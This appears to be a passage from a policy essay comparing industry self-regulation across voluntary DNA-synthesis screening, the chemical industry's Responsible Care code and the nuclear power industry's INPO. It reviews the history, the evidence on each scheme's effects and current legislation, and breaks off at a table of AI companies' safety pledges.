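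Defenders reply that the immediate danger was to health, because biologists were eager to start, and that a wider debate might have taken so long that self-regulation collapsed. The Office of Technology Assessment largely accepted this, and noted that the public gained more influence later. In 1978 Califano added lawyers, ethicists and others to the NIH committee and gave outsiders a fifth of the seats on local ones. *Pathogen Security*, a defense of self-governance, credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first, but someone who wanted Congress to decide would object to that too. The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists reach agreement in under four days, but it also left them with no plan for private companies.

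A similar dispute followed the flu pause. In Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*, Simon Wain-Hobson of the Pasteur Institute in Paris challenged one of the main benefits the signers claimed for their research. He argued that the experiments did not help develop vaccines or drugs, partly because nobody can predict flu outbreaks.

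## Voluntary screening of DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA instead of extracting it from a living thing. They send a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that makes the DNA from chemicals and ships it to them. These companies sell whole genes and short strands called oligonucleotides. Some manufacturers sell benchtop synthesizers, which laboratories can use to make DNA themselves. Most customers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms. Buyers in the United States account for about 30 to 40 percent of world purchases, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

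Nearly all of this trade is harmless, but a few sequences encode a toxin or a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a sample of the virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning about terrorism. In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no longer exists in nature.

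Specialists disagree about how much easier this makes an attack. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) cites skeptics who think that hands-on laboratory skill, which is hard to pass on in writing, remains a serious barrier. Others say that an attacker could get a pathogen in other ways. If they are right, screening DNA orders closes off one of several sources of danger.

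### What a supplier checks

Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known genes and flags any close match to a regulated pathogen or toxin. Since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, an expert must then decide whether the match is a concern. The supplier also confirms the customer's identity, checks government lists of prohibited buyers and, if the sequence is worrying, asks what it is for. The sequence alone often cannot show whether an order is legitimate, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

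No American law requires suppliers to screen DNA orders, but the law does restrict who may possess or export certain sequences, and a supplier that sends one to the wrong person may be liable. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared an ordinary order could make them accomplices. Screening therefore goes beyond the legal minimum, but it also helps protect suppliers from liability.

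### Three attempts at an industry standard

Blue Heron Biotech, an American company founded in 1999, was among the first to screen DNA orders, and it tried out new screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. Many of its competitors did nothing similar. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the story showed suppliers that the misuse of DNA sold by any one of them could badly damage them all.

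That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed an association. They worked out with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) how to report suspicious orders, and they lobbied for clear regulation, hoping to avoid another law like the smallpox statute. The association depended on volunteers and eventually stopped operating.

Five German companies founded a second group in 2007 and drafted a code under which a human expert would examine worrying matches. Expert time was expensive, and in the summer of 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a cheaper standard in which software would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences and no human would review the results. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that the new method was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two suppliers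 had withdrawn it by September.

On November 19, 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol included the expert review that the two companies had just tried to drop. No law made them change course, but the US health department published draft guidance on screening eight days later, so they may have wanted a say in the government's plans. ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founders' announcement, says the founders had been consulting the FBI and other agencies for more than three years.

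Epstein and colleagues write that the industry acted partly to make sure any American rules would be sensible. This differs slightly from the model in which firms restrain themselves to avoid regulation, because the suppliers seem to have feared a badly written law more than regulation itself.

### What members promise

A member of the consortium compares every order with a database of regulated pathogens and at least one general reference database. An expert reviews the matches and accepts the order, accepts it after further checks on the customer, or refuses it. Members keep their screening records for eight years.

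The consortium has tightened these promises several times. By 2017 it had built a shared pathogen database, to be updated every year, and members had agreed to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. In 2020 it recommended screening large mixtures of oligonucleotides. Under the 2024 version of the protocol, members may not sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers that will not identify the final users.

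GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported in 2009 that the five founders made 80 percent of all synthesized genes. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says its members have most of the world's capacity for making genes. Members include BGI and Tsingke, two large suppliers in China, where the government has issued no screening guidance.

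The consortium's share of output overstates the protection it gives, because someone with bad intentions needs only one willing seller, however small. The number of suppliers that screen may matter more. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

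Enforcement within the consortium looks weak. A company must show that it can screen orders before it is allowed to join, but EBRC found no requirement for a later test. There seems to be no public record of the consortium disciplining a member, and its harshest penalty would presumably be expulsion, after which the company could still sell DNA. Researchers have also tested suppliers and reported that many of them filled orders that should have been stopped.

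Lenox's remedy of giving outsiders good information about each firm is awkward here, because publishing the names of suppliers with poor screening would also help the people screening is meant to stop. Monrad and colleagues therefore want companies and governments to maintain some uncertainty about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Regulators can test suppliers in confidence but cannot give customers and journalists all the results.

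### What it costs to be careful

Screening software is becoming a minor expense. SecureDNA, a project started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, offers free software that checks orders in encrypted form, so customers do not have to reveal their designs. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization launched in 2024, offers another free program. Experts' wages and the time spent writing to customers and waiting for their answers are harder to reduce.

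Suppliers seldom publish what they spend on screening, so this example uses invented numbers to show how screening can become a greater competitive disadvantage as prices fall. Suppose a supplier spends an average of $5 per order on screening, mostly on staff. Screening then costs 1 percent of the price of a $500 order. If better technology lowers the price to $50 while wages stay the same, screening costs 10 percent. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge $45 and make the same profit. It can also immediately ship orders that a careful supplier would hold for review.

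When the US health department asked for comments in 2020, respondents said screening had risen markedly as a share of the cost of oligonucleotides, because synthesis kept getting cheaper while expert staff did not. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the White House now acknowledges, in the preamble to its 2026 screening policy, that responsible firms have to compete with others that skip safeguards.

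Even so, the careful suppliers kept screening. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics research center, found widespread voluntary compliance with the government's guidance. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. A large company can spread the cost of a screening system over many orders, and it has more sales to lose in a scandal. A small company may gain more by charging less, and its customers may never ask how it checks them.

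### From advice to a condition of funding

In 2006 the American government's biosecurity advisers recommended mandatory common standards for screening DNA orders, with federal research money going only to buyers who used compliant suppliers. Officials who took up the question the next year preferred voluntary guidance, which they could update more easily as the science changed and which needed no regulator to enforce it.

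The health department issued that guidance in October 2010. The guidance asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA, the form in which they usually sell genes, to verify customers and screen sequences. It left out oligonucleotides, partly because their makers would find screening much harder. Nobody had to comply, not even scientists with federal grants. Some people in the industry complained that the standard was lower than the one they already followed.

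A new version of the guidance in October 2023 covered single-stranded DNA and RNA, resellers, research institutions and makers of benchtop synthesizers. It recommended that suppliers detect dangerous sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, down from 200. It also recommended screening for any sequence known to help an organism cause disease, even if the organism is not on the official lists of pathogens.

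This was still advice, but later that month President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to attach conditions to their research money. The White House published a framework for doing so in April 2024 and revised it in September. From April 26, 2025, scientists with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed the framework, though a supplier's own declaration that it did so was enough.

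President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which left the framework's standing in doubt before the condition took effect. On May 5, in an order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months.

The delay showed how much large suppliers depended on government pressure. In February 2026, with the old framework's status unresolved and no replacement published, AEI wrote that many major companies were still choosing to screen. But these companies knew that a replacement was coming, and dismantling a screening system only to rebuild it would have made little commercial sense.

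Britain published its own guidance in October 2024. It resembles the American advice of 2023, with some additions, such as asking customers to update their details every 18 months. It is voluntary, with no funding condition like the American one to back it up.

### The American policy of November 2026

The White House issued its replacement on November 5, 2026. Once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government will no longer rely mainly on suppliers' own declarations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

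To be listed, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more units with a verified system, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test screening systems and suppliers itself. The industry consortium does not require such tests after a company joins.

The penalties apply to the buyers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy does not bind companies and private laboratories that take no federal money, and the same was true of the gene-splicing guidelines of the 1970s.

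The legal minimum for an American supplier has therefore barely changed. A company that sells only to private customers can still choose not to screen orders. One that wants federally funded customers must screen their orders and may find it simpler to screen everyone's, though the policy does not require this.

A lack of money may also limit enforcement. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomes the move to verified screening but is unsure that NIST will get the funds to do so much work so quickly. NTI points out that a later president could rewrite the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

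### Why careful suppliers want a law

Major American suppliers, including Twist and Ginkgo, have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole domestic market. Twist and Ginkgo had earlier backed bills in line with the 2024 framework. Since they already pay for screening, a mandate would add little to their costs but a good deal to those of competitors that skip it, so the competitor in the earlier example could no longer afford to charge $45 for the $50 order.

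A law would also make each refusal of a suspicious order more effective, because the customer could not so easily buy the same DNA from a supplier that does not check. The careful companies therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to ask for a law, and it is hard to tell from their lobbying which matter more to them.

Support extends beyond the industry. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* describes a June 2026 letter in which biologists, national security experts and the heads of leading AI companies called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Those companies have also asked for regulation of their own products. Franz (2026) argues in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* that economic interests, security interests and industry expertise "all point in the same direction".

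A screening mandate may not serve the interests of small suppliers. They would have to build or rent a screening system and find experts to run it, with fewer orders over which to spread the expense. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a mandate could entrench the largest companies for this reason. They propose a competitive market in outside screening services, working to public NIST standards, so that a small supplier need not build its own system. AEI's paper goes further and argues that uniform standards would help to prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry's dominant firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Whether they would do so depends on the details. A free, government-maintained database of dangerous sequences, which respondents to the health department requested in 2020, would help small suppliers most, while a costly certification process would help their larger rivals.

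Other objections concern what a supplier would have to do. Several commenters on a 2022 draft of the American guidance found its definition of a dangerous sequence ambiguous, and many worried about the cost of investigating false alarms. Vague requirements are a bigger problem for suppliers when they can be fined for breaking them. In 2021, Maryland legislators proposed certifying suppliers and fining uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, replied that the matter needed federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. The sponsors withdrew the bill.

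A company that sells DNA can inspect each order before shipping it, but the maker of a benchtop synthesizer usually no longer tracks the machine once a customer is using it. Commenters on the 2022 draft noted that manufacturers would have to track each machine throughout its life, and that the draft did not include instructions for doing so. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Manufacturers must build this check into the product and keep it working after the sale. Machines already in laboratories are exempt, and the government only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or accept them as trade-ins.

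### Bills in Washington and Brussels

Congress has not yet required screening. Early in 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make suppliers screen their orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026)). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that supports the bill, says it would give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules and cover the makers of benchtop machines. Suppliers would face audits and civil penalties of up to $750,000, or $500,000 for individuals, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

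Members of the House introduced their own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, on August 31, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In July the House had passed a milder bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would give NIST $5 million a year to develop voluntary screening standards. Its supporters on the House science committee promote it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The bill is now before a Senate committee.

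All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI now hopes for passage in the next Congress, and wants the sponsors of the two bills that would make screening mandatory to combine them into one that covers every supplier, whoever its customers are.

The European Union may be the first to make screening mandatory. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders and verify customers. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. The Commission says in the proposal, available on IPEX, a website where European parliaments share documents, that differing or missing national rules raise costs and keep competitors from competing on equal terms. The careful American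 suppliers make a similar complaint.

Screening is a small part of a bill meant mainly to make European health biotechnology more competitive, so what happens to it depends on arguments about many other issues. ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* reports that governments agreed on a position in 2026 on a companion directive about modified microorganisms and the processing of organs, but the screening duty is in the separate regulation. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

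## Safety codes in the chemical and nuclear power industries

The DNA suppliers' consortium seems never to have punished a member, so its history is little help in judging whether penalties matter. Two older American codes are more useful because chemical manufacturers relied on persuasion, while nuclear power companies backed their code with ratings, insurance costs and the threat of a regulator. Each industry acted after a disaster at one company hurt the reputation of the others. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984.

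### What chemical companies promised

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, began in Canada in 1979 as a one-page statement of good intentions. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, recount that a dozen companies agreed to sign it in 1983. Others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the statement as the standard of reasonable care. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the Canadian trade association made signing a condition of membership.

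The American association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted the program in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The industry badly needed better publicity. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

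Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, relations with neighbors, and what customers did with the products. They prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. Members had to work toward "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but the code did not say by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

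Each year a member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. At first members had no deadline for putting the practices in place, and only an outside consultant knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving a committee the names of companies that were lagging. Board members and staff then urged those companies to do more. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and show the ranking to all members.

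The association's official policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Expulsion would have been a mild penalty anyway, since the company would have kept its factories and customers and still benefited from much of the association's lobbying. The association would also have lost the company's dues.

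Starting in 1994, companies could ask for an outside review, and about half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers, who included managers from other chemical companies, checked whether a member had, for instance, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The reviewed company owned the report and decided who could read it.

### Did members clean up faster?

Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports from American factories on their releases of toxic chemicals. In a 2000 study, King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox compared the members with the other firms in the industry.

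Some chemicals do far more damage than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers emergency reporting rules. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the former counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from each plant based on its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far it was above or below that level.

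Their main measure of improvement was the yearly change in this score. The expected level fell as the industry got cleaner, so a firm had to cut pollution as fast as similar firms to keep the same score. Because the industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, a firm could cut its pollution and still get a worse score.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. A simpler measure, the yearly percentage cut in a firm's total weighted releases, gave a similar result. After the program began, yearly improvement increased by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members.

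King and Lenox are cautious about this result. When they controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer significant, but that method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make members improve faster than their competitors.

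### Allowing for firms' choice to join

King and Lenox found that member companies were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and polluted more for their size and line of business. Such differences make it hard to judge the program's effect. A firm that joins because it is finding pollution hard to reduce may improve slowly whether or not the program works, while one that joins because it was going to clean up anyway will make the program look more effective than it is.

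Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used instrumental variables to separate the effect of membership in Responsible Care from firms' reasons for joining. An instrumental variable here is something that makes a firm more likely to join but affects a plant's pollution only through membership. In their example, local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Membership also commits Dow's Louisiana plant to the code, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Conditions at a company's other plants can therefore serve as the instrumental variable.

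This does not work for companies with only one plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used a firm's membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed and the share of its industry that had joined.

The version they published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase offset nearly four years of average progress. When they measured pollution relative to the size of the plant's operations, the increase was 15.1 percent.

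These estimates are reliable only if the instruments are valid. If Dow's engineers learn something in New Jersey that also helps them cut pollution in Louisiana, the two plants are not independent in the way the method requires. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that such transfers were unimportant and checked this with statistical tests. Companies that had belonged to the trade association for years may also have differed from others in lasting ways. But the two studies used different methods, and neither found that the program reduced pollution.

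### Free riders and firms with something to hide

Free riding explains why members might do no better than other firms. Suppose a cleaner plant costs its owner $1 million and improves the industry's reputation, a benefit worth $3 million that companies share in proportion to their sales. (The numbers are invented.) A company with 40 percent of sales gains $1.2 million, so it will build the plant on its own. A company with 5 percent gains $150,000 and will not, although the industry would be better off if it did. King and Lenox make the same point about large companies such as DuPont, which have enough at stake in the industry's reputation to act even if others do not.

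Membership would have to reduce outside pressure on firms for members to do worse than non-members, since both had the same temptation to free ride. King and Lenox describe the code as a possible "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. After an accident, a firm can cite its membership as the evidence of due diligence that Lenox described, and regulators and campaigners may turn their attention to firms that have not joined. That attention could also explain why non-members sped up after 1990.

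The companies with the worst records gain the most from the protection, so they have the strongest reason to join, a problem economists call adverse selection. The membership figures only partly fit this theory. Most of the dirty firms that belonged in 1990 had probably not joined for the code's protection, since they were already in the association when it made the code compulsory. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but King and Lenox did not see large numbers of dirty firms joining the program or clean ones leaving it.

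Some members did change their behavior. Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized companies, some of which said the code had little effect beyond making them write down what they already did. At others, senior managers put considerable resources into it. All 16, however, had begun auditing the safety practices of the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short.

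### Fewer accidents, and a new system of audits

The best evidence for Responsible Care concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the lower figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

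So the same program may have reduced accidents while failing to reduce pollution. One likely reason is that much of the harm from an accident falls on the company itself. An explosion can destroy its equipment, stop production and injure its workers, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if no other company does. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, so a company has less reason to follow advice on reducing it.

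The association began to overhaul the program in 2002. By then, government rules covered about three-quarters of the activities in the original code, compared with 13 percent in 1988. Starting in 2005, the association replaced optional reviews with compulsory certification by independent auditors. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits and must renew their certification every three years.

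Two studies have tested whether the audits helped by comparing the change in members' performance after 2005 with the change at other chemical companies over the same years. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

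These results do not rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. But they suggest that adding auditors was not enough. The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They do not require a particular level of emissions, so a company can pass with modest goals.

### The industry's case and the federal accident rules

The industry judges the program by members' own progress. The American Chemistry Council publishes its members' combined environmental data and reports that they cut their emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent from 2017 to 2023. Its *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (July 2026) reports a third consecutive year of record-low employee injury rates. Without figures for similar non-members, neither trend shows what the program contributed.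 The council also says that it does not independently verify the data.

A proposal to loosen federal accident rules has given members a chance to show what they would do without them. The rules apply to plants that handle large amounts of very hazardous chemicals, and the Biden administration strengthened them in 2024. An industry coalition then asked the new head of the EPA for a meeting about the need to start rewriting them immediately, according to the American Chemistry Council's *ACC RMP Coalition Letter to Lee Zeldin*. The agency announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the 2024 changes, and in February 2026 it proposed what Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* calls "a near-complete reversal".

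EPA's proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, would change provisions on outside audits, studies of safer technologies, employees' involvement in safety, and what companies must tell the public, among others. The Office of Management and Budget lists estimated savings for companies of about $235 million to $242 million a year. The proposal was still not final in late September, when the environmental law group Earthjustice updated its *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

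The American Chemistry Council welcomed the proposal on the day the agency released it. In *ACC Welcomes Chemical Safety Proposal* (2026), it said that members remained committed to preventing accidents through Responsible Care. This is close to the use of self-regulation that Maxwell and colleagues modeled, in which a voluntary program weakens the case for a strict law. The position is also awkward for an association that requires outside audits of its own members. The Chlorine Institute took a somewhat different position in *CI Urges Changes in RMP Proposed Rule to Support a Performance-Based Approach*. It asked for fewer prescriptive rules but said that its members relied on strong regulation as well as voluntary practices.

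Little public evidence shows what individual members have done in response. Many of the 2024 requirements were not due to apply until 2027, so companies have not yet had to choose between keeping those precautions and dropping them. If the EPA adopts its proposal, the number of members that still carry out the safer-technology studies will be a useful test.

The two sides also disagree about whether accidents are getting more common. The EPA counts 81 reportable accidents at regulated plants in 2023, down from 147 in 2014. *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* (Gross, 2026) reports that chemical releases that hurt or killed people have risen by nearly 50 percent in recent years. Both can be true if they cover different years or kinds of accident. In May, a group of states and cities commented that the agency had not given a sufficient basis for changing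 the rules (California Attorney General, 2026).

### A chemical code that expelled members

American chemical distributors adopted their own code in 1991 and enforced it much more strictly. Their association suspended several companies for missing the first deadline for self-assessments. In 1995 it expelled three others for refusing to send their policies to an outside reviewer. After voting in 1998 to require on-site inspections, it expelled nine more for refusing them.

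The distributors were no more public-spirited than the manufacturers. Nash explains that they had to satisfy their suppliers, because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products. Each manufacturer sent its own auditors with its own questions, and the distributors wanted a single inspection that every manufacturer would accept. A distributor that failed to satisfy its suppliers could lose its supply of chemicals, a much more serious penalty than expulsion from a trade association.

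The Canadian manufacturers' association also went further than its American counterpart, introducing outside verification in 1994 and asking one member to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public. Members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to government requirements, but report that members and outsiders thought the code had spread the cuts beyond a few leading companies.

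### How nuclear companies police one another

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set its own standards of excellence and make sure that companies met them. In December 1979 the electric utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first head was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Every American company that operated a power reactor joined. Some proposals for an AI standards body use INPO as a model.

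The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because nuclear executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Federal law also ties reactor owners together financially. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay.

INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work, inspecting equipment and questioning managers. It compares the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum. From the mid-1980s INPO rated each plant from 1 (best) to 5.

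INPO keeps its plant ratings from the public, but once a year, in a closed meeting, its president told the industry's chief executives how every plant had scored. An executive whose plant did badly had to hear its score in front of other executives who could suffer for its poor performance. Rees considered this one of INPO's most powerful tools, because it got the attention of the only person in each company who could order expensive changes.

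Insurance added financial pressure to the embarrassment of a poor rating. Utilities insure their reactors through a mutual company that they own together. The company requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. An owner therefore pays more to insure a badly run plant, and the other owners have a direct interest in an accurate rating because they would have to help pay for an accident.

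The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, stands behind INPO. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO does not routinely report its members to the NRC, but King and Lenox write that it has twice shared its assessment of a plant. In one case, the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown.

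### The Peach Bottom shutdown

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of pressure from other companies without the regulator. For several years, INPO criticized how the Philadelphia Electric Company ran the plant, but its inspectors returned to find many of the same problems. The company's executives knew how poorly the plant compared with others and still did not fix the problems.

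On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. Others had played video games and thrown paper balls while supposed to be watching the reactors. The agency later fined the company that ran the plant $1.25 million, but the shutdown cost the company far more because it had to replace the electricity the plant would have produced. The first reactor did not restart until 1989.

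INPO was more effective after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric produced a plan for reforming the plant, but INPO's president, Zack Pate, rejected it in a January 1988 letter to the company, and the NRC received a copy. Pate blamed the company's top management as well as the operators and called the episode an embarrassment to the industry. Within weeks the company's president resigned and its chairman announced he would retire early.

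INPO's inspections had identified the trouble years before the shutdown, but its private criticism had not made the company act. Pate's letter was much harder to ignore because the company needed the agency's permission to restart its reactors and was unlikely to get it while the rest of the industry considered its managers unfit.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began its work. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the 2000s many went a whole year without one of these shutdowns. Workers' exposure to radiation fell sharply, and reactors' output rose from around 60 percent of the maximum to around 90 percent. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Rees concluded that INPO deserved much of the credit for the progress made by the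 early 1990s.

INPO's members have no comparison group because every American utility that ran reactors belonged to it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a program at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. In the chemical industry, researchers could compare members with more than a thousand firms that had stayed out.

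After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also ordered dozens of improvements to equipment, control rooms, staffing and emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Utilities had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Some of the worst plants closed permanently, which raised the industry average.

Operator training shows how closely industry self-regulation and federal regulation are connected. INPO set up a program to accredit utilities' training courses, and in 1985 the NRC endorsed it instead of writing detailed rules. A federal court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, so the agency issued them in 1993, basing them largely on the industry's program. Because a voluntary practice had become part of the legal minimum, any benefit from it since then is attributable to both self-regulation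 and the law.

INPO's inspectors can also miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during that time.

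Outsiders have trouble judging INPO's inspections because its reports are confidential. A campaign group sued to see the copies held by the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them. Supporters of secrecy argue that plant staff speak more openly when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. King and Lenox think that effective self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. In the nuclear industry, the NRC plays that part, and the public has to trust it to do so properly.

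Penalties do not explain the whole difference between INPO and Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had a few dozen companies with similar plants, while the chemical association had well over 100 members making very different products. A nuclear accident anywhere threatened every reactor owner with closure, but a chemical company could survive a competitor's accident with a damaged reputation. Utilities in the 1980s were also mostly local monopolies. State regulators usually let them pass the cost of safety on to customers, who could not switch to a cheaper supplier.

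That last advantage weakened from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and many reactors had to sell their power at market prices. INPO still kept all its members and unplanned shutdowns continued to decline, although Lenox's account of self-regulation suggests that some owners would start cutting corners on safety. Competition had made careful operation more profitable, since an owner could no longer charge customers for the cost of an idle reactor. The NRC could also still close a dangerous reactor.

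## What AI companies pledged to governments and what they did

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a reactor if its owner ignored INPO's criticism. When AI companies began making safety promises to governments in 2023, no regulator had a comparable power to enforce them. The companies have made three main rounds of pledges.

| | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
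|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 16 companies | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main promise | Test models, secure them and report on them | Publish a safety framework and withhold models that are too dangerous | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
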